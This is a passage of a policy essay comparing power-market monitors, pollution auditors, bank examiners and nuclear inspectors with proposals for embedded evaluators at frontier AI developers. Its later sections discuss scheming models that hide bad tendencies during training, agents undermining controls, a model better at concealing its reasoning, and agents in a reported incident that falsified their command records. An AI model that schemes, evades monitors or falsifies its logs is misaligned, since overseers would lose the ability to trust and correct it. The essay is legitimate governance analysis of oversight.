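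| Cost | The price cap already limits what customers pay | Households would still pay billions for data centers that companies may never build |
| Reliability | The last two auctions bought too little, and removing demand would mean buying even less | A separate auction should buy what data centers need |
| Timing | The date has been fixed since 2024, and a late change would disrupt the market | Two and a half years would remain, and FERC might be unable to undo the results later |

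PJM's lawyers told FERC that such a "sweeping change" could not reasonably be settled in an emergency case, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). FERC had issued no order by November 30, and without one the auction would go ahead.

The fall in utilities' forecasts supports the monitor's position, because it suggests that the auction could waste money on supply for data centers that will not be built. PJM's worry about reliability is also serious, because buying too little capacity can cause blackouts. A separate purchase protects against them only if PJM can complete it, and its first attempt this year did not go well.

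SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, offers a rival explanation for the high prices. It spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimated that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They had earlier named PJM's auction design and modeling as the main reasons for rising bills.

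The monitor and SemiAnalysis could both be right. Suppose plants offer 100 units of capacity, and the price is $50 when demand is 100 units or less and $300 when it is higher. Demand starts at 90 units, and data centers and a modeling error each add 8, bringing it to 106. Removing either one lowers demand to 98 and the price to $50, so an analyst could blame either for the entire increase. The monitor's $29.4 billion is best read as the cost that would disappear without data centers if nothing else changed. It does not rule out other causes, and adding it to SemiAnalysis's figure would count some of the same money twice.

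### Five limits on monitors

These cases reveal five different limits, and better contracts would remove only some of them.

| Limit | Clearest example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the operator | PJM in 2007 and SPP | FERC protected PJM's monitor from dismissal; SPP's board committee took over the monitor's budget |
| Disputed remit | MISO's transmission plan | FERC ruled for the monitor |
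| Advice without force | PJM's December 2026 auction | PJM's board refused a delay |
| Regulators with other aims | Texas in 2021 | The commission left the prices alone |
| The monitor's own mistakes | The $16 billion estimate in Texas | The monitor published lower figures |

Dependence seems the easiest to reduce. Bowring was unwilling to make a formal referral against PJM in 2007, when he was its employee. He later brought several public complaints as head of an outside firm that PJM could not dismiss without FERC's approval. FERC's rules also changed over those years, but the same person was monitoring the same market, so his more secure position probably explains much of the difference. He kept the work despite the complaints, and PJM filed a new contract with his firm in December 2024 (PJM, 2024).

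Monitors' advice is deliberately non-binding. If PJM had to follow its monitor's advice, a private contractor would in effect decide who pays for the data center boom, a decision that voters and their representatives have a better claim to make. An operator's refusal is not in itself a sign that monitoring has failed, because the operator is sometimes right.

Regulators' other aims are harder to deal with. The Texas commission worried about bankruptcies, which was part of its job, and a government overseeing AI might hesitate to delay a model if it thought a foreign rival was about to catch up. Letting that government choose the evaluator would not help. In Texas, it helped that the monitor's letter was public, because legislators and reporters could press the commission to explain itself. If the monitor had made a confidential referral instead, they might never have known that it disagreed.

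Publicity also exposed the weakness of the $16 billion estimate within days, because traders and utilities knew how much of their power they had bought at the market price. Few outsiders could check an evaluator's claim about an unreleased AI model this way, but a second evaluator with the same access could, much as New England's outside firm can check the region's internal monitor.

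## Statistical studies and field experiments on monitoring

PJM's monitor won its case about the capacity cap and lost the one about data centers, but even many such results would not show how much difference monitoring makes overall. That effect is hard to measure in power markets. The best evidence comes from studies of pollution auditors in India and bank supervisors in the United States.

### How many of its monitor's recommendations PJM adopts

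The simplest measure of a monitor's influence is the share of its recommendations that the grid operator adopts. This seems easy to calculate for PJM's monitor, because its reports list each recommendation's priority, the date it first appeared and its status, such as adopted, partially adopted or not adopted.

The latest annual report, for 2025, contains 15 new recommendations, seven of them high priority. Monitoring Analytics marked all 15 as not adopted, but there had been limited time to adopt them. Five first appeared in that report, and none was much more than a year old.

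The full list is much longer and hardly shrinks. It had 236 entries in the report for 2020, according to PJM (2021), and 239 in the report for 2022. PJM (2023) sorted those 239 as follows:

| PJM's category | Number | What PJM meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 12 | PJM and the monitor agree that it is done |
| Actionable | 17 | PJM plans to act in the coming year |
| Assessment | 34 | Needs more analysis first |
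| Archived | 45 | Low priority |
| Inactive | 137 | PJM plans nothing further in the near future |

The categories add up to 245, six more than the total PJM gave, but either way PJM had adopted about 5 percent. Agreeing with a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out, and nine years earlier PJM had said it agreed with about a quarter of the recommendations in the report for 2013, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Differs with Most IMM Recommendations* (2014).

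The 5 percent is a poor measure of the monitor's influence. PJM suggested dropping the 12 adopted recommendations from later reports, which would let the unadopted ones accumulate. Suppose a monitor makes 20 recommendations a year, and the operator adopts ten of them within the year and never adopts the rest. If the monitor drops each adopted recommendation after reporting it once, the list after ten years has 100 unadopted recommendations and ten recently adopted ones. The adoption rate appears to be 9 percent, although the operator adopted half of the recommendations.

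PJM and its monitor, Monitoring Analytics, also disagree about what counts as adoption. PJM (2025) said that it "has adopted" the recommendation to run every plant that fails the market power test on its cost-based offer. In April 2026 Monitoring Analytics still listed the recommendation as not adopted. The rule can't take effect until PJM's delayed software is ready, and even then PJM will have followed only part of the recommendation. Some plants have several cost-based offers, for example because they can burn two fuels, and the monitor wanted the owner to say which one applied. FERC let PJM use a formula that picks the cheapest.

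The 137 inactive recommendations are not all refusals. PJM classed a recommendation as inactive if FERC had rejected it, if PJM's members could not agree on it, if it was really addressed to another body, or if PJM thought it had already dealt with it.

Counting also gives every recommendation the same weight, even though one of the 15 new ones is for PJM to keep a full list of the plants subject to a technical rule and another would require large data centers to bring their own power plants.

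Nine of the 12 adopted recommendations took effect on October 1, 2022, and concerned reserves, the spare capacity that PJM pays to have ready. The monitor says the reforms, which were based partly on its advice, ended the withholding of synchronized reserves, which come from plants that can respond within minutes. But in May 2023 PJM raised its requirement for these reserves by 30 percent because plants had responded poorly when called. The monitor thinks this inflated prices, and it judged the market's results for 2025 uncompetitive. PJM says it needs the extra reserves until plants perform adequately in at least five consecutive events. Someone who only counted adopted recommendations would consider the 2022 reforms a success and miss the poor plant performance and the dispute over prices.

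A count of adopted recommendations would also miss slow progress. In 2012 the monitor first asked PJM to change how it compared different kinds of plants in the market for regulation. FERC rejected the idea, and the monitor's report for 2022 still listed it as not adopted. In October 2025 PJM introduced a new design for that market, which the monitor calls a significant improvement despite its remaining flaws. Thirteen years of criticism may have contributed to the change, but a count can't show whether it did.

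The worst problem with judging a monitor by its adoption rate is that the monitor could raise it by asking only for changes the operator already wants. Judging AI evaluators by the share of their advice that developers follow would likewise reward them for mild advice.

The history of a single recommendation can be more useful. Since 2018 the monitor has asked PJM to stop paying uplift to plants that ignore its instructions. Uplift cost PJM's customers $765 million in 2025 and includes the kind of make-whole payment that JPMorgan exploited in California. In 2023 PJM called the recommendation actionable, meaning that PJM planned to address it in the coming year, but in April 2026 the monitor still listed it as not adopted. PJM evidently thought the advice worth acting on, so this looks more like delay than disagreement.

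### What economists have measured in power prices

Prices affect buyers more directly than recommendations do. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak compared California's actual prices with estimated prices under perfect competition from June 1998 to October 2000, a period that includes the first months of the state's power crisis.

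They estimated what the auction price would have been if every plant had offered power at cost. They calculated what each fossil-fuel plant cost to run, using its fuel efficiency, fuel prices, maintenance costs and the price of pollution permits, and ranked the plants from cheapest to most expensive. Because plants break down, they simulated random outages many times, using typical breakdown rates rather than the owners' outage reports, which might have been false. They also accounted for neighboring states supplying less power at a lower price. They took the cost of the last plant needed in each hour as the competitive price.

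California's wholesale power bill rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The economists split the increase into three parts:

| Cause | Share of the increase | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher production costs | 21 percent | $1.5 billion |
| Higher profits that sellers would have made even under perfect competition | 20 percent | $1.4 billion |
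| Market power | 59 percent | $4.1 billion |

The middle row exists because plants with higher costs set the price for every plant, as plant B did for plant A in the three-plant example. In the quieter months of the first two years, prices were close to competitive levels.

Throughout this period, California's grid operator had an internal monitoring unit and an outside committee of economists, which Wolak chaired. Both could analyze the problem and publish their findings, but only FERC could impose strong price controls across the West. It did so in June 2001, and prices fell. But natural gas also became cheaper, Californians cut their electricity use, and the state signed long-term contracts with generators, so the fall in prices doesn't show how much the price controls achieved, let alone what the monitors achieved.

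Comparing markets is no easier. In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (2008), Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia simulated prices in California, New England and PJM for the summer of 1999, once with sellers behaving competitively and once with sellers using their market power. In PJM and New England, many large sellers had also promised to supply retail customers at fixed prices. They had less reason to raise wholesale prices, because high prices could hurt them if they had to buy power to keep those promises. When the simulations left out these commitments, the resulting prices were far higher than the real ones. Someone who saw lower markups in PJM than in California and credited PJM's monitor would have overlooked the effect of these commitments.

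Wolak later wrote *Market Power Mitigation Mechanisms for Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2021) with Christoph Graf, Emilio La Pera and Federico Quaglia. It is mainly about how mitigation rules work and how to design them, so it doesn't measure what a monitor adds either.

Monitoring Analytics' own data have the same limitation. In 2025 the plants setting PJM's real-time price had local market power 16 percent of the time. In about five-sixths of those cases, the plant's offer was at or below its stated cost, which is encouraging. But PJM's software applies the offer caps, and the monitor's contribution is mostly to check the costs beforehand. Measuring that contribution would require knowing what costs owners would claim if nobody checked.

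None of these studies isolates the effect of having a monitor, and a study of whole markets probably could not. FERC has required a monitor in every regional market it regulates, so there is no similar market without one. The monitors also arrived at about the same time as the auctions, the offer caps and the data rules. Even if FERC removed some monitors at random, the six markets it regulates would be too few to separate the monitors' effect from everything else that affects prices.

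An experiment inside one market would be more practical. PJM's monitor could choose a random sample of outage claims for full inspection and tell only some owners in advance that their claims might be in it. If those owners then reported fewer breakdowns than the others on days when power was scarce, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of the threat of inspection. Economists have already tried something similar with factories.

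### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer. Fees were often too low to pay for proper readings.

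Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The experiment assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory no longer had a choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for real measurements.
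- Technical staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

The other factories kept the old system. The researchers had independent readings taken at both groups of factories to check the accuracy of the auditors' reports.

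Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution that includes soot and dust. The real figure was 59 percent, so auditors falsely reported roughly half of the factories as compliant.

The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Many auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and those who reported honestly under the new rules kept misreporting readings under the old ones. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character or skill. A good reputation may therefore not be enough to make an evaluator reliable when the company being evaluated chooses and pays it.

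The factories then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions varied from one factory to another, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. The drop was modest compared with the change in the reports, but it shows that honest reports led to better behavior, which few studies of auditing have shown. The regulator's powers probably helped, since it could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off.

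The experiment's main weakness is that the factories got all the changes as a package. It cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or whether the higher fee alone produced much of the effect. Auditors faced back-checks from the start, so even the first year's results combine the effects of the threat of getting caught and the new way auditors were paid.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment by the same four economists on whether more inspections would help. Here the inspectors were the regulator's own staff. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than when they chose where to go.

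The inspectors already had a fair idea of which factories were worst, so sending them elsewhere wasted much of their time. This is some support for letting monitors choose what to investigate. FERC was more suspicious of discretion when it wrote Order No. 719, but it was worried about monitors choosing how to apply the rules to a company, which gives them more power over it than choosing which plant to examine.

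### Two supervisors for the same bank

Many American banks hold state licenses, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a schedule that the banks do not choose. Inspections come every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition. After each one, the examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on factors such as its capital, loan quality and management.

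This schedule works almost like an experiment. Because the two examiners take turns at the same bank, researchers can compare their ratings directly. If banks could choose their examiner each time, weak banks might choose the lenient one, and researchers couldn't tell whether a low rating was due to the bank or the examiner.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used it to do so in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012; final version 2014). According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered 1996 to 2010 and included only banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better. Co-author Amit Seru said that including banks with worse ratings did not change the results.

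Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when a federal examiner was in charge. Presumably some of those loans had already been bad for a while, and banks acknowledged it only under the stricter examiner.

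Agarwal and colleagues also found that the more lenient a bank's state examiner was relative to the federal one, the more likely the bank was to get into serious trouble later. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states with lenient examiners may differ in other ways, such as having a less stable local economy.

The study's explanation for the leniency changed between versions. The 2012 version gave industry capture as a possible explanation for some of the differences between states. A 2013 version attributed the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

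That is somewhat reassuring about the revolving door, which the American Public Power Association wanted FERC to restrict for market monitors, but less reassuring about regulators in general. A state examiner who spares a bank because the town depends on it has not acted corruptly, but the bank still has bad loans. The Texas commission had a similar motive after the 2021 blackouts, when it feared bankruptcies.

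### Examiners who work inside large banks

Examiners work all year at the offices of the largest American banks, so they are a closer parallel to embedded AI evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, supervises most of these banks. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how well the OCC protects its examiners from capture.

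GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) lists several safeguards the OCC already had. The OCC moved the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years. Other staff reviewed examiners' findings before the bank received the final conclusions, and examiners with a conflict of interest had to withdraw.

GAO still found gaps and made nine recommendations. The OCC had no policy of checking data that might reveal conflicts of interest when it picked a team to examine a bank. Examiners and their managers did not have to record important conversations with bankers, even though these could influence whether the OCC took action. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that examination teams also had to delete drafts of key documents.

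The deleted drafts matter because they may be the only evidence of capture. If an examiner wrote "unsafe" in March and the final report said "needs improvement" in May, someone with both versions could ask why the wording changed. Without the draft, nobody would know that it had. The 2007 disputes over drafts at PJM could be investigated because the emails and revised texts survived. An AI developer and its evaluator could keep every draft at very little cost.

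GAO reviewed the OCC's procedures but did not measure whether its examiners were too lenient, so the review shows where capture could occur but not how often it did. GAO also could not compare examiners based inside banks with examiners who visited. The OCC once planned to move its staff out of the large banks' offices to prevent capture, which would have allowed this comparison. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that Joseph Otting, who ran the agency during the first Trump administration, canceled the plan as impractical.

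There is better evidence on the related question of whether it helps to have supervisors nearby. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened after the OCC closed some of its local offices. Compared with similar banks in the same area that had a different regulator, the affected banks paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. Being close therefore seems to have helped examiners more than it corrupted them, since moving supervision farther away should have made banks more cautious if local examiners had been captured. But examiners who work inside a bank presumably feel more pressure to get along with people there than examiners who work from an office in the same city.

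Being close also helps little if nobody acts on what examiners learn. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, federal supervisors did not always act on the underlying risks they had found at big banks that later failed, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019).

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than bank regulators by stationing resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. They work there full-time and can walk around the plant and read its records. But the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors during the years when acid was eating a hole in its reactor lid.

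The lid, called the reactor vessel head, was made of thick carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. The reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid, leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid and slowly dissolved the carbon steel around them. Workers found the damage in March 2002, while the plant was shut down for refueling. Nuclear Engineering International described a hole of about four by five inches that went six inches down to the stainless steel. Only the lining there still held back the cooling water, which was under very high pressure, and it was never meant to do so alone.

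NRC investigators found that there had been evidence of corrosion since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to identify it. In 2000, during an earlier refueling, a resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head, and the plant then ran for almost two more years. GAO (2004) reproduced the picture in its report on the incident.

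An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to the summary in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed FirstEnergy for giving safety problems too little attention and the NRC for failing to bring together information it already had when assessing the plant. Only two such cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987, so an inspector might well have mistaken the rust for a cleaning problem. The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

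The NRC also had a chance to shut the plant down sooner. Other reactors had developed cracks in the same kind of tube, and in late 2001 NRC staff considered ordering Davis-Besse to close for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. This is some of the clearest documented evidence of a regulator putting a company's interests ahead of its own job, but officials at headquarters made the decision, not the inspectors who spent every day at the plant.

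Davis-Besse shows that inspectors can have full access, look at the right piece of equipment and still not understand what they are seeing. An evaluator inside an AI company could have the same problem when reading a log of a model behaving strangely, especially if nobody had seen that behavior cause harm before. But one accident cannot show that resident inspectors are useless. They may have prevented many others, which would leave far less of a record than the hole at Davis-Besse did.

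### Which features have causal evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for not letting a company choose or pay its inspector, because it comes from a randomized experiment that found a large effect. Power markets apply this rule only partly, since the regulator chooses the monitor in Texas but not in PJM.

Random assignment would be harder to copy than independent payment. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors with similar skills. Only two outside firms monitor the American power markets, and few organizations can evaluate a frontier AI model in depth. Having a public body pick the evaluator is probably the closest practical substitute, although nobody has tested whether it works as well.

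The same experiment included rechecking as one part of a package, so its results support the package well but don't show whether rechecking works on its own. The bank study adds to the case for a second opinion, since federal examiners often lowered ratings that state examiners had left alone. Both kinds of review depend on having something definite to check. A second team can measure the same smokestack or go through the same loans, and a second AI evaluator could rerun a test on the same model. A judgment that a company's safety procedures are good enough would be much harder to recheck.

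The evidence for physical presence is weaker. The study of closed OCC offices suggests that distance makes supervision worse, but the extra inspections in Gujarat had little effect. Neither study tested the effect of having an inspector work inside the company every day, so the argument for doing that still rests mainly on long practice in banks and nuclear plants.

The case for rotating individual inspectors, as the OCC does every five years, also rests on practice. The bank study used alternating agencies to compare two supervisors and did not test whether the alternation made banks safer, so it isn't evidence for rotation. Rotation also removes inspectors who know the equipment. At a plant like Davis-Besse, an inspector who has watched the same equipment for eight years is more likely to notice new rust than one who has just arrived.

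## Proposals for monitors inside AI developers

Nobody has tested monitors inside AI developers the way economists tested auditors in Gujarat. The case for them rests on argument and on comparisons with other industries, mostly banking and nuclear power. The main proposals would all let outsiders see far more of what happens inside these companies, but they differ on who the outsiders should be and who should act on what they find.

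### Officials or private evaluators

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills would give both jobs to government officials. He models them on bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, question staff and then decide how strongly to react. The essay summarizes his 2025 article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*.

Under this plan, the law would require companies to accept supervision if they wanted to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills prefers judgment to detailed rules because rules for AI go out of date quickly and a government that watches closely can wait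 to see which risks are real before it restricts anything.

Michael Bennett, building on Wills's article, argues that supervision should be continuous and that each developer should have its own team of supervisors. Scheduled inspections suit industries where most of the danger comes with a new product, but an AI developer can create a new danger at any time by using an unreleased model internally. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest banks. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so supervising them with teams of that size would take at most 120 people. Bennett doubts that the supervisors would need permanent desks at the developers, since British bank supervisors mostly manage without permanent desks at the banks.

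Under both plans, one agency would do the work that power markets split between the monitor and FERC. That would save time, because nobody would have to write a referral and wait for an answer. But a supervisor who approved a developer's safeguards would later have to judge whether they had failed, the kind of self-review that worried FERC. Wills concedes that broad discretion can also lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply.

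Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in 2026 for private evaluators with government backing. They would investigate incidents and also keep a permanent presence in each company, reading its message channels and logs and talking to its executives. He gives four reasons for preferring them to officials:

- the government lacks the expertise, and evaluators can hire faster
- several agencies are competing to run AI policy, and evaluators could work for whichever wins
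- the developers' safety teams already know the evaluators and would say less in front of officials
- officials working inside private companies would be too great an intrusion

Power markets support the first reason, since FERC relies on outside analysts even though it has its own surveillance staff. The second is less convincing, because much of a market monitor's influence comes from everyone knowing which agency will receive its referrals. Evaluators who could end up working for any of several agencies would have no such backing until it was settled which one.

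Leicht would prefer legislation but doubts that Congress will pass it in time, so he would start by having the White House tell developers that it expects them to admit evaluators. Evaluators who saw an imminent danger would phone an official. A phone call is much faster than a FERC case, but it may leave no record, and nobody would have to act on it or explain why they hadn't.

He also wants evaluators to watch the whole company, because decisions about how to train a model can matter long before there is a product to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) likewise argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A similarly broad remit let MISO's monitor keep commenting on transmission plans.

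### GovAI's seven choices

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, leave most of the response to the developer itself. They identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment begins. Most of their answers have a parallel in power markets:

| Question | Charnock and colleagues' answer | Power markets |
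|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on agents' access, and model alignment | Offers, costs, outages, market rules and the operator's conduct |
| How to gather information | Live systems, staff and documents | The operator's databases and staff, and companies' records on request |
| How long to stay | Continuously | Continuously |
| When to look harder | After serious incidents or major changes | Whenever the monitor sees a reason |
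| Who sets the terms | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | FERC's rules and the tariff, plus a contract |
| What to publish | Detailed reports at least every quarter | An annual report and shorter quarterly ones |
| Where to take serious concerns | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | FERC |

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing software or running experiments. Developers use other AI models to read the agents' records and flag bad behavior. Evaluators would check how much of the agents' work these models cover, how often they miss bad behavior, and whether a person reviews their flags in time. Evaluators would also try to break out of the sealed environments meant to confine the agents.

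Alignment means, roughly, that a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test for it in versions saved during training as well as in the finished model, because a model can show a bad tendency partway through training and hide it by the end.

They argue for a continuous presence mostly by pointing out the faults of the alternatives. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators can choose a moment that suits it. A fixed schedule gives it time to tidy up, and a review that begins after an incident depends on the developer to report the incident. Findings from any of these reviews soon go out of date because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. The argument is persuasive and matches practice in power markets, where a monitor that came once a year would miss most of the auctions.

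The proposed terms are weaker than New York's when an evaluator asks for more information. A developer could refuse if it gave the evaluator a specific reason, and nobody would rule on whether the reason was good. In New York, the grid operator can go to a court or regulator if a company withholds data.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would distort the public record. If evaluators completed ten reviews, four of them unfavorable, and developers blocked three of those four, the public would see seven reports, one of them unfavorable, and the failure rate would look like 14 percent instead of 40. The final recommendations leave the clause out. Under them, developers could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and they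 would have to publish their reasons for declining any advice.

### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets minimum terms for the same kind of arrangement. In addition to the conditions on access, pay and retaliation, it calls for:

- evaluators that no developer owns or governs, and that do no other significant business with the developer they assess
- several evaluation organizations in each company, free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff
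- prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board
- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access, with a time limit on redactions

The first of these is stricter than FERC's rule, which lets a grid operator pay its monitor for other work related to the operator's markets. The second would extend New England's hybrid arrangement to every developer.

The weak point is redaction, which the Forum would allow only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Almost anything inside an AI company could count as intellectual property. In the power markets, FERC settles disputes over what can be redacted, but under the letter's terms the developer and the evaluator would have to settle them alone, and the evaluator depends on the developer for access.

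### Checking what a developer claims

Terms of access don't define what counts as a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this by having evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. The method focuses on scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Charnock and colleagues suggest most of the tests in the right-hand column.

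| Claim | How an evaluator could test it |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive for subversion | Take a random sample of training tasks and see whether cheating earns a reward |
| Strong tests suggest the model has no tendency toward subversion | Repeat the tests, add new ones, and try them on versions saved during training |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Search the agents' records, after checking that they are complete |
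| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | Plant examples and count how many the monitoring software catches |

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the method to monitoring software. Their six claims include that it covers every internal use of a model, that it would detect a model operating without authorization, and that the software itself deserves trust.

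The closest equivalent in power markets is the PJM monitor's check of a plant's offers against its owner's fuel cost policy. Checking a company against its own statements works even when outsiders could not have written the rule themselves. But PJM has to approve the policy first, and an owner that breaks it pays a penalty. If no one has to approve a developer's claims, the developer can protect itself by claiming less. "Our software covers all agents with access to customer data" is easier to defend than "our software covers all agents", but the narrower claim may leave out the agents that matter most. Apollo's fixed list makes this harder, if developers accept the list.

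The claims also differ in how much a test can establish. One log entry can disprove the third claim, but no search can fully prove it. For the fourth, if an evaluator plants 60 examples and the software catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 examples, all caught. Even then, the result holds only for behavior like the planted examples, and a scheming model may do something nobody thought to plant.

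### How well the power-market model fits

The grid operator PJM normally has little reason to hide a generator's outage records from its market monitor, because it doesn't share the generator's profits. An AI developer supplies nearly all the evidence about itself, so a monitor would have to rely on the company it oversees. A market monitor has to do that only when it investigates the grid operator, and PJM's experience in 2007 suggests how uncomfortable that can be.

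Evaluators can partly make up for this by comparing sources. If the documents describe one procedure and the engineers describe another, at least one account is wrong. Private interviews therefore matter more in AI than in power markets, where monitors rely mostly on auction data. However, employees who know that evaluators are reading a message channel may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

AI evaluators also have no benchmark as firm as a plant's running cost. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, and that good tests are hard to build. Two evaluators using different tests could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

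Bennett thinks the lack of an agreed measure strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because a fixed rule would probably measure the wrong thing. That is a good reason to let evaluators choose what to investigate, but it helps less when they want someone to act on what they find, because the developer can always dispute the test.

An AI evaluator with a serious concern may have no agency with powers like FERC's to report it to. Even a sympathetic agency would not help much more without clear rules to enforce. FERC itself rejected the complaint about data centers when PJM's monitor could not point to a broken rule.

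Acting quickly also matters more in AI than in power markets. JPMorgan gave back $125 million, and the wait probably did most of its victims no harm. But nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model or undo an attack that an AI agent has carried out on another company's systems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI for this kind of reason, and argues for liability rules that push companies to act before an accident. Wills also doubts that lawsuits alone can deal with the largest risks.

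The difference between power markets and AI is one of degree, since blackouts can kill people and many AI problems, such as an agent having more access than it needs, are easy to reverse. But when a harm would be permanent, a regulator can't wait for proof, so it will sometimes stop things that were safe. FERC rarely has to choose between waiting for proof and blocking a bid that may be harmless.

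Two differences make AI developers easier to monitor than power markets. There are very few frontier developers, whereas PJM's monitor has to follow hundreds of companies. AI agents also leave far more evidence than traders do, because they often write out their reasoning as they work, while traders may never record theirs. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which monitoring software caught 52 percent of bad behavior on average without access to this reasoning and 80 percent with it.

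The second advantage may not last. OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than its predecessor at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. Records can also be incomplete or false. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and some agents had learned to falsify the record of their commands. Power market monitors have a record that plants can't alter, the grid operator's meter readings, although a plant can still lie about a breakdown.

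### Trade secrets and cost

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their methods. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators use company laptops, see only what their work requires and take no copies away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can look at sensitive material and publish only the conclusion.

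These replies answer most of the objection. Market monitors have long seen the secrets of competing companies, under similar restrictions. But a frontier model is a much more attractive target for foreign spies than a plant's fuel contract, and Wills acknowledges that hackers could target supervisors because of their access.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise prepare its model for them. That is harder for anyone working on the developer's laptops. An AI test may soon become useless once it is published, whereas New York can publish its thresholds for offers and lose relatively little.

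The legal risk is harder to remove. A court can order an evaluator to hand over its notes, much as a federal court made Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, developers that invite scrutiny take on a risk that more secretive rivals avoid. This is a better reason to require assessments of every developer than to have none.

Cost is a smaller problem, at least for the developers. Using AI to analyze the records of the Hugging Face incident cost about $400,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some staff time.

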